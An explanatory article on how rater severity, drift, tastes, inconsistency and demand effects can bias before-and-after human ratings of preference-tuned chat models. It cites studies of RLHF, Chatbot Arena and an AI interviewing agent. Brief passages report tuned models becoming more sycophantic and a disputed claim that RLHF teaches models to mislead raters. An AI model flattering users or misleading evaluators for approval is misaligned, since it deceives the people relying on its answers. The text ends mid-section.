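# Confounds in before-and-after human evaluations of preference-tuned models

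## How human ratings are used to show that preference tuning improved a model

Preference tuning further trains a language model on judgments, made by people or another AI system, about which answers are better. Developers apply it late in building a chat model, after the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. To show that it helped, they commonly ask people to rate answers from the versions before and after tuning, and report the difference in ratings as the gain.

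The difference between the ratings before and after tuning can have causes other than the tuning. The raters, their standards, the prompts or the instructions on what to look for may have changed between the two sets of ratings. A small sample can also produce a difference by chance. Concerns like these predate chat models. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and sorted the complaints in them into 22 recurring concerns, including inconsistent criteria in human evaluation and comparisons that change several things at once.

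### What the tuning does

The best-known preference-tuning method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into the instruction-following model InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model is the usual "before" in a before-and-after comparison.

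Contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, higher for answers that people tend to prefer. Finally, the SFT model generated answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusted the language model towards higher scores. A penalty kept the language model from moving too far from the SFT model.

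Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the RLHF objective on paper and found that the language model's own probabilities can stand in for the reward. Training then works directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. For each answer, let its "rise" be the logarithm of its probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under a fixed reference model, normally the SFT model. The loss for one pair is

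loss = −log σ(β × (rise of the preferred answer − rise of the rejected answer))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β sets how strongly the reference model holds the new one back. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one.

Preference tuning is now often one stage among several. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how the openly documented OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. This process can involve few human judgments. OLMo 3's DPO data, for example, include 125,000 pairs that come from a heuristic and another 125,000 that GPT-4.1 judged. According to the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026), builders of reasoning models and agents often skip preference tuning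 entirely. Companies that do use it seldom run it only once. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how they keep updating the preference data, the evaluation prompts and the reward models.

The measured gain from preference tuning depends on which model is used as the "before" model. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to the untuned GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to the SFT model of that size 73.4% of the time. The comparison with GPT-3 also includes the effect of training on example answers, so a claim about preference tuning itself should rest on the comparison with the SFT model.

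### Three ways to express a gain

The win rate is the share of side-by-side comparisons in which raters prefer one model's answer. Two equally liked models each win half the time, so a convenient effect size is the preference margin, which is the win rate minus one half. InstructGPT's preference margin over the SFT model is 23.4 percentage points.

The reported win rate depends on how ties are counted. Suppose raters prefer the tuned model in 40 of 100 comparisons, prefer the untuned model in 20, and declare 40 ties. Dropping the ties gives the tuned model a win rate of 67%, while counting each tie as half a win for each model gives 60%. Researchers use both rules. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, dropped ties when they analysed votes from Compar:IA, a French government site for comparing chat models, while *GenAI Arena* (2024), which describes a similar platform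 for generative models, splits them evenly.

On a rating scale, raters score each answer separately. Ouyang and colleagues collected ratings of overall quality from 1 to 7 alongside the preferences. A scale records information that a vote doesn't, since a model that wins 70% of its comparisons may win them narrowly or by a wide margin. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014), in *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?*, cited this as a known objection to ranking translation systems against each other. Their own reason for returning to scores was that relative judgments make it hard to track improvement over the years. However, people use scores differently. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, described a public website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote. They chose votes over scores because it is hard to hold so many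 different people to one grading standard.

Elo scores, which come from chess, condense the results of many pairings into one number per model. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, then

probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model at 1200 should therefore beat a model at 1100 about 64% of the time, and a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. InstructGPT's 73.4% would amount to a lead of roughly 176 points. The original Elo method updates the ratings after every match, and Chatbot Arena later replaced it with the Bradley–Terry model, which fits all the comparisons together. *MedArena* (2026), a comparison of models by clinicians, reports both. (Bradley–Terry is also the model of human choice behind the reward model in RLHF and the loss in DPO.)

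Elo scores have no natural zero, so adding 50 points to every model on a leaderboard does not change the predicted win rates. If a model scored 1050 last year and its successor scores 1100 today, we can tell whether and how much the model improved only if some unchanged models appear in both sets of comparisons and link the two scales.

### Side by side, or one round after another

In a concurrent paired design, the same rater sees both models' answers to the same prompt side by side and judges them at the same time. In a sequential design, raters evaluate each model in a separate round, perhaps months apart, and the developer then compares the two average ratings.

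The choice of design is separate from the choice of measure. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) reports an experiment that used a rating scale in a paired design. Three annotators saw 50 pairs of answers in random left-right order, with the model's identity and the condition hidden, and gave ratings from 1 to 5. Side-by-side votes can also be used in a sequential design. If the old model won 50% of its comparisons with a fixed rival in January and the new model won 60% against the same rival in June, the before-and-after comparison is sequential even though every vote was side by side.

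Even a careful company can end up with a sequential design if it evaluates each version as it ships and then looks back over the series. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied a firm whose AI agent conducts job interviews. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches between March and August 2026. One reviewer scored alone until 21 May, when a stricter colleague joined and took about half of every later batch. The raw scores flattened out, but once Zhang and Esposito adjusted for who had scored each recording, they found that the agent had improved.

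### Which terms cancel

A simple equation makes the difference between the designs exact. Treat each score as a sum:

score = model quality + rater severity + prompt difficulty + effect of instructions + noise

Every term is in points on the rating scale. Severity is negative for a strict rater and positive for a lenient one, and a hard prompt also contributes a negative number. The instructions can lower all scores, for example by requiring harsh penalties for errors. Noise is everything else, such as a lapse of attention or an unusually lucky answer.

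Zhang and Esposito use a shorter version of this equation. Specialists in educational and psychological testing use a more careful one, the many-facet Rasch model. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) apply it to ratings of hate speech in *Rating the Raters*, and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to ratings of summaries. The Rasch model adds and subtracts the same kinds of terms, but on the log-odds of giving the next higher category, so the step from 1 to 2 can differ in size from the step from 4 to 5. The plain sum is enough to show what goes wrong.

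Now subtract the "before" score from the "after" score. In a paired design the rater, the prompt and the instructions are the same on both sides, which leaves

difference = (quality after − quality before) + noise

In a sequential design the averages of the two rounds leave

difference = (quality after − quality before) + change in average severity + change in average difficulty + change in instructions + noise

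| Term | Paired, side by side | Sequential, separate rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Model quality | Remains; this is the gain | Remains; this is the gain |
| Rater severity | Cancels | Remains if raters or their standards changed |
| Prompt difficulty | Cancels | Remains if the prompts changed |
| Effect of instructions | Cancels | Remains if the instructions changed |
| Noise | Remains; shrinks with more ratings | Remains; shrinks with more ratings |

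A hypothetical example shows how a change of raters can look like an improvement in the model. Two models are equally good, and a rater of average severity would give each of them 4.5 out of 7. In January, Ana and Ben each rate half of the old model's answers. Ana scores a full point below average and Ben scores exactly average, so the old model's mean is 4.0. By June, Cara, who scores 0.6 above average, has replaced Ana. She and Ben rate the new model, and its mean is (5.1 + 4.5)/2 = 4.8. The developer announces a gain of 0.8 points, which comes entirely from replacing Ana with Cara. The only clue in the data is that Ben's average has not changed. If Ana had rated both models side by side, she would have given each about 3.5, and Cara would have given each about 5.1, so neither would have had reason to prefer one model.

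The leftover terms can also hide a gain, as Graham and colleagues found. They asked crowd workers to score, on a 100-point scale, the best machine translation systems from the 2007 and 2012 rounds of an annual competition. The workers scored both years' output in the same study, but each year's systems had translated that year's sentences. The 2012 systems scored only 4.5 points higher on fluency. To compare the difficulty of the two sets of sentences, the researchers ran one current system on both. It scored 5.9 points lower on the 2012 sentences, which were evidently harder. Adding that difference back gives an estimated improvement of 10.4 points, more than twice the raw figure. This correction again relies on the additive assumption, here that the 2012 sentences were harder by the same amount for every system, which is probably only roughly true.

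There is good evidence that the cancellation holds in practice for severity. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed about 1.26 million blind votes from Chatbot Arena on pairs of models that never changed. Voters became harder to please during 2024, when the share of votes that rejected both answers as bad rose by 1.91 percentage points a month. Among the votes that picked a winner, however, the stronger model's share showed no trend. The 2023 data are much sparser and less consistent, with the stronger model's share falling for some months, so the clear result applies only to 2024.

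### What pairing leaves in

Severity cancels because it hits both answers equally. A taste does not have to. Suppose a rater likes some feature of an answer, and one model's answers show it more often. The equation then needs another term, the rater's taste multiplied by how often the model shows the feature, and subtraction leaves

taste × (frequency after − frequency before)

A feature contributes nothing to the difference in ratings only if the rater does not care about it or both models show it equally often. Tuning can easily change how often a model shows a feature. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement, in which the model goes along with the user, more than doubled in OLMo-3-7B after the DPO stage. In a hypothetical example, if a rater unconsciously awards half a point for agreement and the model's rate of agreement rises from 25% to 60%,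 the tuned model gains an average of 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 points. Neither showing the responses side by side nor hiding the models' names removes this gain.

In the Compar:IA votes, where voters do not know which models they are comparing, Zilinskas and colleagues found that answers with more bold text won more often, even after they accounted for the model that produced each answer and for other features, including length. One standard deviation more bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning, enough to turn an even match into a win rate of about 52.6%. This correlation may reflect a taste for bold text, but models may also use more bold text in answers that are better organised. Even so, a shift of 2.6 percentage points would matter to anyone reporting a preference margin of three or four points.

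Raters' individual tastes roughly average out over a large group if they pull in opposite directions, but shared tastes do not. This is a problem when evaluating RLHF, which trains the model towards whatever its raters liked. Using held-out raters, who produced none of the training data, guards against tastes peculiar to the original group. Ouyang and colleagues found that held-out raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training raters did. However, this check would not detect the effect of a taste that most people have, because the held-out raters would probably share it.

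### Why more ratings do not help with a confound

A confound is anything besides the tuning that differs between the two conditions and can affect the ratings, such as the change from Ana to Cara. Confounds produce bias, which is the amount by which the measured gain would still be wrong, on average, if someone could repeat the same study endlessly. Noise is variation that differs from one rating to the next and is as likely to raise the measured gain as to lower it.

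The distinction matters because the two respond differently to more data. If each round has n independent ratings, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, then

expected squared error of the measured gain = bias² + 2σ²/n

Only the noise part contains n. If σ is 1.2 points in the example with Ana, Ben and Cara, and each round has 500 ratings, the false gain of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.08. With 2,000 ratings per round, the standard error drops to about 0.04 but the false gain is still 0.8, so the larger study gives the same wrong answer with a narrower confidence interval.

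"More data" here means more ratings from the same people. If a developer drew many raters at random for each round, strict and lenient raters would tend to balance out, and differences in severity would behave like noise. Two or three raters per round are far too few for this, and even a large number would not correct for a shift in everyone's standards between rounds.

*RLHF-V* (2023) splits the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer into the behaviour people truly prefer, shallow features that happen to accompany it, and random variation in wording. The random variation does not mislead the training, but it raises the amount of data needed. The shallow features can mislead it, because the model may learn them instead of the preferred behaviour.

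### Preferred and better

Even a comparison with no confounds supports only the claim that these raters preferred the tuned model's answers, not that the answers are better. Zilinskas and colleagues make this point about arena rankings, which measure preference and do not directly measure accuracy or capability. A fondness for bold text is therefore part of what the study set out to measure if the claim is "people like you will prefer this model", but it is a bias if the claim is "this model gives better answers".

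Ratings may not match people's preferences, even before any question of accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors judged answers to prompts other people had written and had to guess what those people wanted. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, arguing that many raters' responses express no settled preference because people make up an opinion when asked. When they removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Their argument mainly concerns judgments about values, and it seems weaker for questions such as which of two summaries is easier to read.

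Researchers disagree about how far approval and correctness diverge after tuning. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely rose. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of that result to major bugs. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. Developers can avoid relying on either paper by measuring accuracy directly. Ouyang and colleagues measured one kind of error, how often models made things up on tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text. InstructGPT did so 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

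## Changes in who rates and how strictly they rate

In a sequential design, any change in the raters' average severity directly changes the measured gain. The average can change because different people do the rating or the same people become stricter or more lenient. Raters may also answer the same question differently on different days without any trend, which has the less obvious effect of shrinking the preference margin.

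### A stricter reviewer who hid an improvement

The interviewing agent that Zhang and Esposito studied is the best-documented case of a change of raters hiding a gain. The study did not test preference tuning. The firm instead changed the agent's code, its prompts and the voice model it ran on, so the case is only an analogy, but the measurement problem is the same.

The agent interviews job candidates by video call for micro1, a recruitment firm. Reviewers checked each of the 2,611 recordings against nine groups of items, such as response delay, audio quality and the structure of the conversation. Zhang and Esposito averaged the nine results into one index and expressed it in standard deviations. Reviewer A scored recordings in all 14 batches, and reviewer B is the stricter colleague who joined in May. (A third reviewer scored 47 recordings in a single batch.)

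Reviewer B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations below reviewer A's on interviews from the same batches. Batch alone explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%. After removing the reviewers' effects, the researchers estimated that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August. The raw scores showed almost none of this improvement because they flattened out when B joined. Their trend was 0.002 standard deviations a month, compared with 0.102 after the adjustment.

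The size of the distortion follows from the study's equation for a single score:

score = agent's quality in that batch + reviewer's severity + noise

In a batch average, each reviewer's severity counts in proportion to the share of the batch that he or she scored. Subtracting an earlier batch average from a later one therefore gives

change in average = change in quality + sum over reviewers of (change in share × severity) + noise

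The sum in the middle is the roster term. It is zero if every reviewer's share stays the same, or if all reviewers are equally strict. Because the shares always add up to one, adding the same constant to everyone's severity doesn't change the term. Only differences in severity matter, so we can set A's severity to 0 and B's to −0.79.

Suppose A scores the whole of the first batch and B scores half of the last. B's share rises from 0 to 0.5, so the roster term is 0.5 × (−0.79), or about −0.40. The raw gain is then 0.53 − 0.5 × 0.79 ≈ 0.14, about a quarter of the 0.53 improvement. If B had scored two thirds of the last batch, the raw gain would have been about zero, and with any larger share the agent would have seemed to get worse.

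The real figures are close to this. In the last complete batch, on 10 August, B scored 112 of 260 recordings, or 43%, which makes the roster term −0.34. Between 9 May and that date the adjusted score rose by 0.48 and the raw average by only 0.13.

B's arrival also made the agent look better on "critical failures", which reviewers flagged when something ruined the interview, such as lost data or audio badly out of sync with the video. B was more lenient than A on this measure, flagging 2.0% of recordings compared with A's 5.0%. The "any failure" measure in the table also counts interviews that the reviewer rated 6 or less out of 10 for overall impression.

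| Measure | Raw change per month | Adjusted for reviewer | Reviewer A's scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index (standard deviations) | +0.002 | +0.102 | +0.124 |
| Critical failures (percentage points) | −1.16 | −0.78 | −0.97 |
| Any failure (percentage points) | −1.96 | −0.97 | −1.12 |

About half of the raw fall in failures of any kind came from the change in reviewers. Both failure trends were statistically significant in the raw data, but neither was after adjustment. A firm that read only the raw figures would have missed the improvement in the index and overstated the improvement in failures.

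B's strictness varied by item, so a single correction for it would not have fixed this. The gap between the two reviewers was 1.40 standard deviations on response delay and 0.13 on conversation structure. They mostly agreed on whether something had happened, such as the video freezing, but disagreed on judgments of degree, such as whether a pause was too long. Ratings of chat answers are nearly all judgments of degree, so raters' strictness probably differs at least as much there.

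### Different crowds, same stories

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, tested whether a crowd's ratings stay steady from day to day. They asked workers on Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks to rate the same 200 human-written stories from 1 to 5 on three different days, with three ratings per story. The entry requirements were the same each day, but nobody could take part twice, so differences between the days reflect who took part and are not evidence that anyone's standards drifted.

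Different workers also rated stories by GPT-2, an early language model, first alone and then beside the human-written stories for the same prompts.

| Stories and how workers saw them | Coherence | Relevance to prompt | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, day 1 | 4.11 | 3.71 | 3.37 |
| Human, day 2 | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.73 |
| Human, day 3 | 4.05 | 3.46 | 3.42 |
| GPT-2, alone | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
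| Human, beside GPT-2 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| GPT-2, beside human | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |

The average likability rating of the human stories rose by 0.36 points between the first day and the second, although the stories were identical. Chance would seldom produce a difference above about 0.12 if each day's 600 ratings were independent. But a few very productive workers rated more than half of the stories, so the ratings were not independent, and each day's average depended heavily on who those workers were. GPT-2's stories seem slightly more likable than the human stories if we use the human stories' ratings from the first day, and clearly less likable if we use those from the second.

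GPT-2's stories scored 0.79 points lower on relevance when workers rated both kinds of story side by side, but only 0.02 to 0.27 points lower, depending on the day, when workers rated each kind separately. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that people adjust the scale to what they are reading, so those who see only incoherent stories rate them more generously. If so, a sequential design can hide a gain even when both groups of raters are equally strict by temperament, because the group that sees only the old model's output rates it leniently and the group that sees only the better model's output expects more.

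Experience seems to help. Three English teachers rated all the human stories and, a week later, all the GPT-2 stories, and they still scored the human stories higher for coherence (4.38 versus 3.73). They said they had needed 10 to 20 stories to get used to the scale, whereas most of the crowd workers rated only one or two.

Recruitment and screening affected scores at least as much as the day of rating did. Workers from countries where English is not the main language gave the human stories 3.45 for coherence. Removing people who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story raised the second day's coherence score from 3.92 to 4.33. A developer who changed suppliers or began screening out hasty raters between two rounds could therefore shift an average by 0.4 points without changing the model. Side-by-side comparisons are much less affected by such changes, as the similar verdicts of InstructGPT's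 held-out labelers suggest.

### What overlapping raters can reveal

Suppose one rater gives the old model an average of 4.0 in January and a different rater gives the new model 4.8 in June. The 0.8-point difference combines the improvement in the model with the difference in how strictly the two raters score, and these ratings alone can't separate the two.

If both people rate the new model in June, each taking a random half of the answers, the first might give it an average of 4.3 and the second 4.8. They are rating the same model, so apart from noise, the half-point gap must be a difference in severity. The first rater's average rose from 4.0 to 4.3, so the improvement is 0.3.

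Raters do not all have to overlap with one another, as long as an unbroken chain of overlaps connects them. If Ana rates in January and March and Ben rates in March and June, their overlap in March makes the January and June scores comparable. In the interview study, reviewer A scored part of every batch, so all 14 batches were linked.

The method depends on two conditions. First, the way answers in a batch are divided between raters must be unrelated to difficulty. If the stricter rater gets the harder answers, the calculation counts their difficulty as severity. Second, the gap in strictness between raters must stay the same over time. Zhang and Esposito checked this second condition in the nine batches that A and B shared. B was stricter in all of them, but the gap varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, which is more variation than sampling error would explain.

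This matters little for a trend over five months but can matter a good deal for a single batch. If B scores half of a batch and rates 0.53 lower than A that fortnight, a correction that assumes a gap of 0.79 makes the batch's average 0.13 too high. Zhang and Esposito accept that their adjustment is a poor guide to the level of any one batch, yet a before-and-after comparison of two models often rests on one batch for each.

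Overlap also cannot detect a drift that all raters share. Suppose everyone becomes more lenient by an amount d between January and June. Each June score is then

score = (quality + d) + severity + noise

Quality and d appear only as a sum, so no analysis of these ratings can separate them. If both raters grow more lenient by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same, and each rater's scores rise just as they would if the model had improved. Using only one long-serving rater doesn't solve this. Reviewer A's scores alone give a trend of 0.124 standard deviations a month, but part of that could be A growing more lenient, provided that B did too.

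Zhang and Esposito assume that no such shared drift occurred, which is plausible because the checklist did not change. They also have some evidence from outside the ratings, since support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues from May to September. Job candidates file the interview tickets and have no reason to share the reviewers' drift. The tickets are better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size, because the candidates changed too. Referrals supplied 79% of applicants to jobs posted in April and 44% of applicants to those posted in August. Chat developers can check for drift more directly with anchor items, which are fixed answers that raters score again in every round.

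### Drift among exam markers

Most of what we know about how the same raters' strictness drifts comes from exam marking, where organisations have to defend small differences in scores. Zhang and Esposito cite Congdon and McQueen (2000) for the finding that raters differ in strictness and also become more or less strict over time.

Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, looked for changes in how markers scored a single exam, the 2002 Advanced Placement paper in English literature. Some markers became more or less accurate during the marking, and others began to use the scale's categories differently. For instance, a marker might stop giving the top score but mark middling essays as before. Shifting all of that marker's scores by the same amount would not correct this, because the change affects only the best essays.

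A rater's severity is hard to predict over longer periods. Lamprianou, Tsagari and Kyriakou (2020), in *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination*, followed the markers of a national writing exam from 2002 to 2014. They found that individual markers' characteristics were unstable and difficult, though not impossible, to forecast from one year to the next. The group became steadier when its membership stayed much the same, and less steady in years with many newcomers and few returning markers. Developers should therefore not reuse a correction for a rater's severity a year later, and a large turnover of raters is a reason for extra caution about the ones who stayed.

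Even when raters' strictness drifts, the effect on final results can be small. Measurement Inc., a company that scores exams, reports on a large testing programme in which mathematics marking was fairly stable and marking of short English answers became slightly stricter. Essay markers became stricter on some traits and more lenient on others. Together, these shifts changed students' final scores by less than one point, on scales 432 to 582 points wide. The company has an interest in reassuring its clients, but the finding suggests that detectable drift need not be serious. It may not carry over well to model evaluation, because a student's result usually combines many kinds of question, including some that need no human judgment, while a model's average rating may depend entirely on human judgment.

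### Has experience of chatbots raised people's standards?

People who rate chatbots today have probably used much better ones than raters had in 2023, so they may expect more. The best evidence is Chen and colleagues' analysis of Chatbot Arena votes. For pairs of models that never changed, the share of votes that rejected both answers averaged 17.1% between May 2023 and August 2024 and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had enough votes in both years for a direct comparison.

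Rejections rose by 1.90 points a month among voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, so a changing crowd of voters does not explain the overall rise. Among a much smaller set of people who judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points. The site identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may sometimes be a household or an office. Newer voters were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived.

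Harder prompts are the obvious rival explanation for the rise in rejections. The log contains no prompt text, so the researchers could not compare votes on identical prompts. They instead adjusted for labels of language, topic and difficulty, which barely changed the result. On easy English prompts with a single exchange, rejections still rose by 1.30 points a month.

This is good evidence that standards rose, but weaker evidence that experience of chatbots raised them. Adjusting for how many votes each person had already cast on the site reduced the rise within voters from 1.90 to 1.50 points, so experience on the site seems to account for at most about a fifth of it. The newcomers' harsher ratings suggest a cause outside the site. The most obvious candidate is better chatbots, but nobody recorded which ones the voters had used. The average quality of the models on the site rose almost in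 a straight line over these months, so its effect cannot be separated from that of anything else that was growing at the time. Voters were no harsher after seeing a strong model in the previous comparison, which counts against an immediate contrast effect but not against slow adaptation. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle this, in which people are shown stronger or weaker AI and then all rate the same saved answers.

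Whatever its cause, a drift of this size could outweigh the gain from preference tuning. At 1.71 percentage points a month, raters would reject an unchanged model's answers about ten points more often after six months. A developer who measured the share of acceptable answers in two rounds six months apart would need a real improvement of about ten points to show no decline.

By the researchers' ratings, a typical model on Arena in August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical model from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of all comparisons on the site in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Someone who tracked only that share would have concluded that chatbots had made no progress. Arena voters are volunteers who apply whatever standard they like, and the standards of contractors with written guidelines may well drift less.

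### Different answers to the same question

A rater's judgments can also change without the rater becoming stricter or more lenient overall. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people chose between two AI answers to the same query, then judged the identical pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Choices originally rated "slightly better" were so unreliable that the researchers left them out when testing models.

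A simple model shows what this does to a win rate. Suppose every rater has a settled preference but picks the wrong side with probability e, independently each time. Two answers from the same rater agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

observed preference margin = (1 − 2e) × true preference margin

Agreement of 68% corresponds to a slip rate of e = 0.2, which shrinks the win rate's margin over 50% to 60% of its true size. A model that raters really prefer 70% of the time then shows a win rate of only 62%. The 68% is a rough estimate because it comes from ten people and 75 comparisons. A plausible range is 57% to 79%, and wider still because the comparisons share raters. Slips are also surely more common on close calls than on obvious ones.

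In a concurrent paired design, slips like these make a real gain look smaller but cannot create a gain where there is none. A sequential design can show a false gain when the slip rate changes, even if every vote is side by side. Suppose a model wins 62% of its comparisons with a fixed rival in January. By June the developer has recruited more careful raters, whose slip rate is 0.1 instead of 0.2. The model now wins 66%, even though it hasn't changed and the raters are no stricter.

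How consistently people rate seems to depend on what they are asked to judge. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two answers were, then judged some pairs again after a long delay and with the order reversed. No rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. Similarity is probably easier to judge consistently than preference, because it depends less on taste or mood.

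### When unstable raters also lean one way

The slips in this model are random. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that real inconsistency is often not random and can push the average in one direction. They used two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored the answers that models gave them in conversation. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Few people had rated exactly the same thing twice, so the researchers used software to find items with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent.

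By this measure, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms were inconsistent. Both figures should be interpreted with caution. The PluriHarms comparison rests on seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of them, so different ratings for those pairs can be reasonable. The three pairs they considered equivalent are better evidence, and 16.7% of the ratings on those differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

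PRISM does contain some exact repeats. The researchers closely examined 44 of them, chosen because the scores differed, so these cases show what instability looks like but not how common it is. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real preference to report, and another 14 as preferences made up on the spot. In one of those 14, a person scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and at 54. A reader could fairly see that answer as balanced or as evasive.

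In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. In the same data, 18.6% of majority verdicts flipped when the researchers removed highly inconsistent raters. The gap in ratings is the most important result for before-and-after comparisons because it suggests that inconsistency is not only noise around a shared opinion, and that removing inconsistent raters can raise the average harm rating as well as make it more precise.

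The 13.2-point figure is the difference in mean rating between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, although the paper's summary says that filtering shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points, if both halves gave equally many ratings. Removing the same number of raters at random would also flip some close verdicts, so inconsistency doesn't explain all of the 18.6%. Part of the pattern may also come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Harsh raters may therefore look reliable just because they are harsh. These are also ratings of prompts, which may behave differently from choices between two answers.

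Even so, the result shows how better quality control can become a confound. A developer who starts removing inconsistent raters after the first round changes the roster, and if the remaining raters are systematically harsher, the roster term is not zero. This would be hard to predict from the raters' backgrounds, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. Applying the same filter to both rounds would at least avoid introducing this difference.

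### Stress as a possible shared cause

Raters' judgments might also shift with the conditions they work under. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who annotate under sustained stress may come to prefer different answers, perhaps ones that offer stronger and more immediate emotional validation. In their model a rater in state s prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability

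σ(score of y in state s − score of y′ in state s)

where σ is the logistic function. A bad mood that lowers both scores equally cancels, but a state that makes one kind of answer more appealing acts like a taste and does not. If such states vary independently from person to person and centre on the usual preference, they behave like noise and average out. If a deadline or a run of disturbing material affects a whole team in the same way, adding more people from that team will not remove the shift.

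Rater stress could bias a before-and-after comparison if working conditions changed between the rounds, or if a stressed team happened to prefer something the tuning made more common. This is still a hypothesis, and the size of any effect is unknown. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to test it but report no measurements. They note that most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from people who moderate or label harmful content, and much less comes from people who compare ordinary chat answers. Public datasets are of limited use for studying this because they rarely record workload, breaks or what a rater had just been reading.

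## Raters' expectations and the wish to please the researcher

Even if the raters and their standards stay the same, ratings can rise because of what the raters believe. A demand effect is a change in ratings caused by raters guessing what the researcher hopes to find. An expectation effect is a change caused by what raters have heard or believe about the model.

### From a cue to a changed rating

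Both effects start with a cue, such as the words "new model" above an answer. In a demand effect, the rater infers that the team wants the new model to win and favours it, perhaps without thinking its answer is better. In an expectation effect, the rater infers that the new model is probably better and reads its answer more charitably, for example by forgiving a vague sentence or not checking a date. The resulting rating is sincere but biased by the label. Assuring raters that the team has no favourite might reduce a demand effect, but it wouldn't change a rater's belief that newer models are better.

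Evaluations of language models can contain several such cues:

| Cue | What raters may infer about the team's hopes | What raters may infer about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's name or version | The team wants its latest version to win | A newer or more famous model is better |
| Order of the rounds | The second round is meant to show progress | The later model is the improved one |
| Recognisable style | This answer comes from the team's own model | This answer comes from the advanced model |
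| Feedback from the research team | The team likes answers of this kind | Answers of this kind are good |
| Pay or future work that depends on agreeing with the team | Matching the team's verdict is safer than giving one's own | Little or nothing |

A rater's expectations add another term to the equation for a score, which cancels only if it is the same for both models. Side-by-side rating removes differences in how severely raters score, but it may make this problem worse if the models' names are visible, because raters can see exactly which answer to favour.

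### Preferring the interviewer's product

Orne (1962) argued in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* that people in an experiment try to work out its purpose and often want it to succeed. He called the cues they rely on "demand characteristics". These include rumours about the study, the instructions, the experimenter's manner and the procedure.

*Yours is Better!* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) measured how large the resulting bias can be when people compare two technologies. The researchers interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, all either auto rickshaw drivers or university students. Each man watched a music video on two phones and said which looked better, or that they looked the same. In the first experiment, the phones, players and videos were identical, but the interviewer said that one phone used "my new player".

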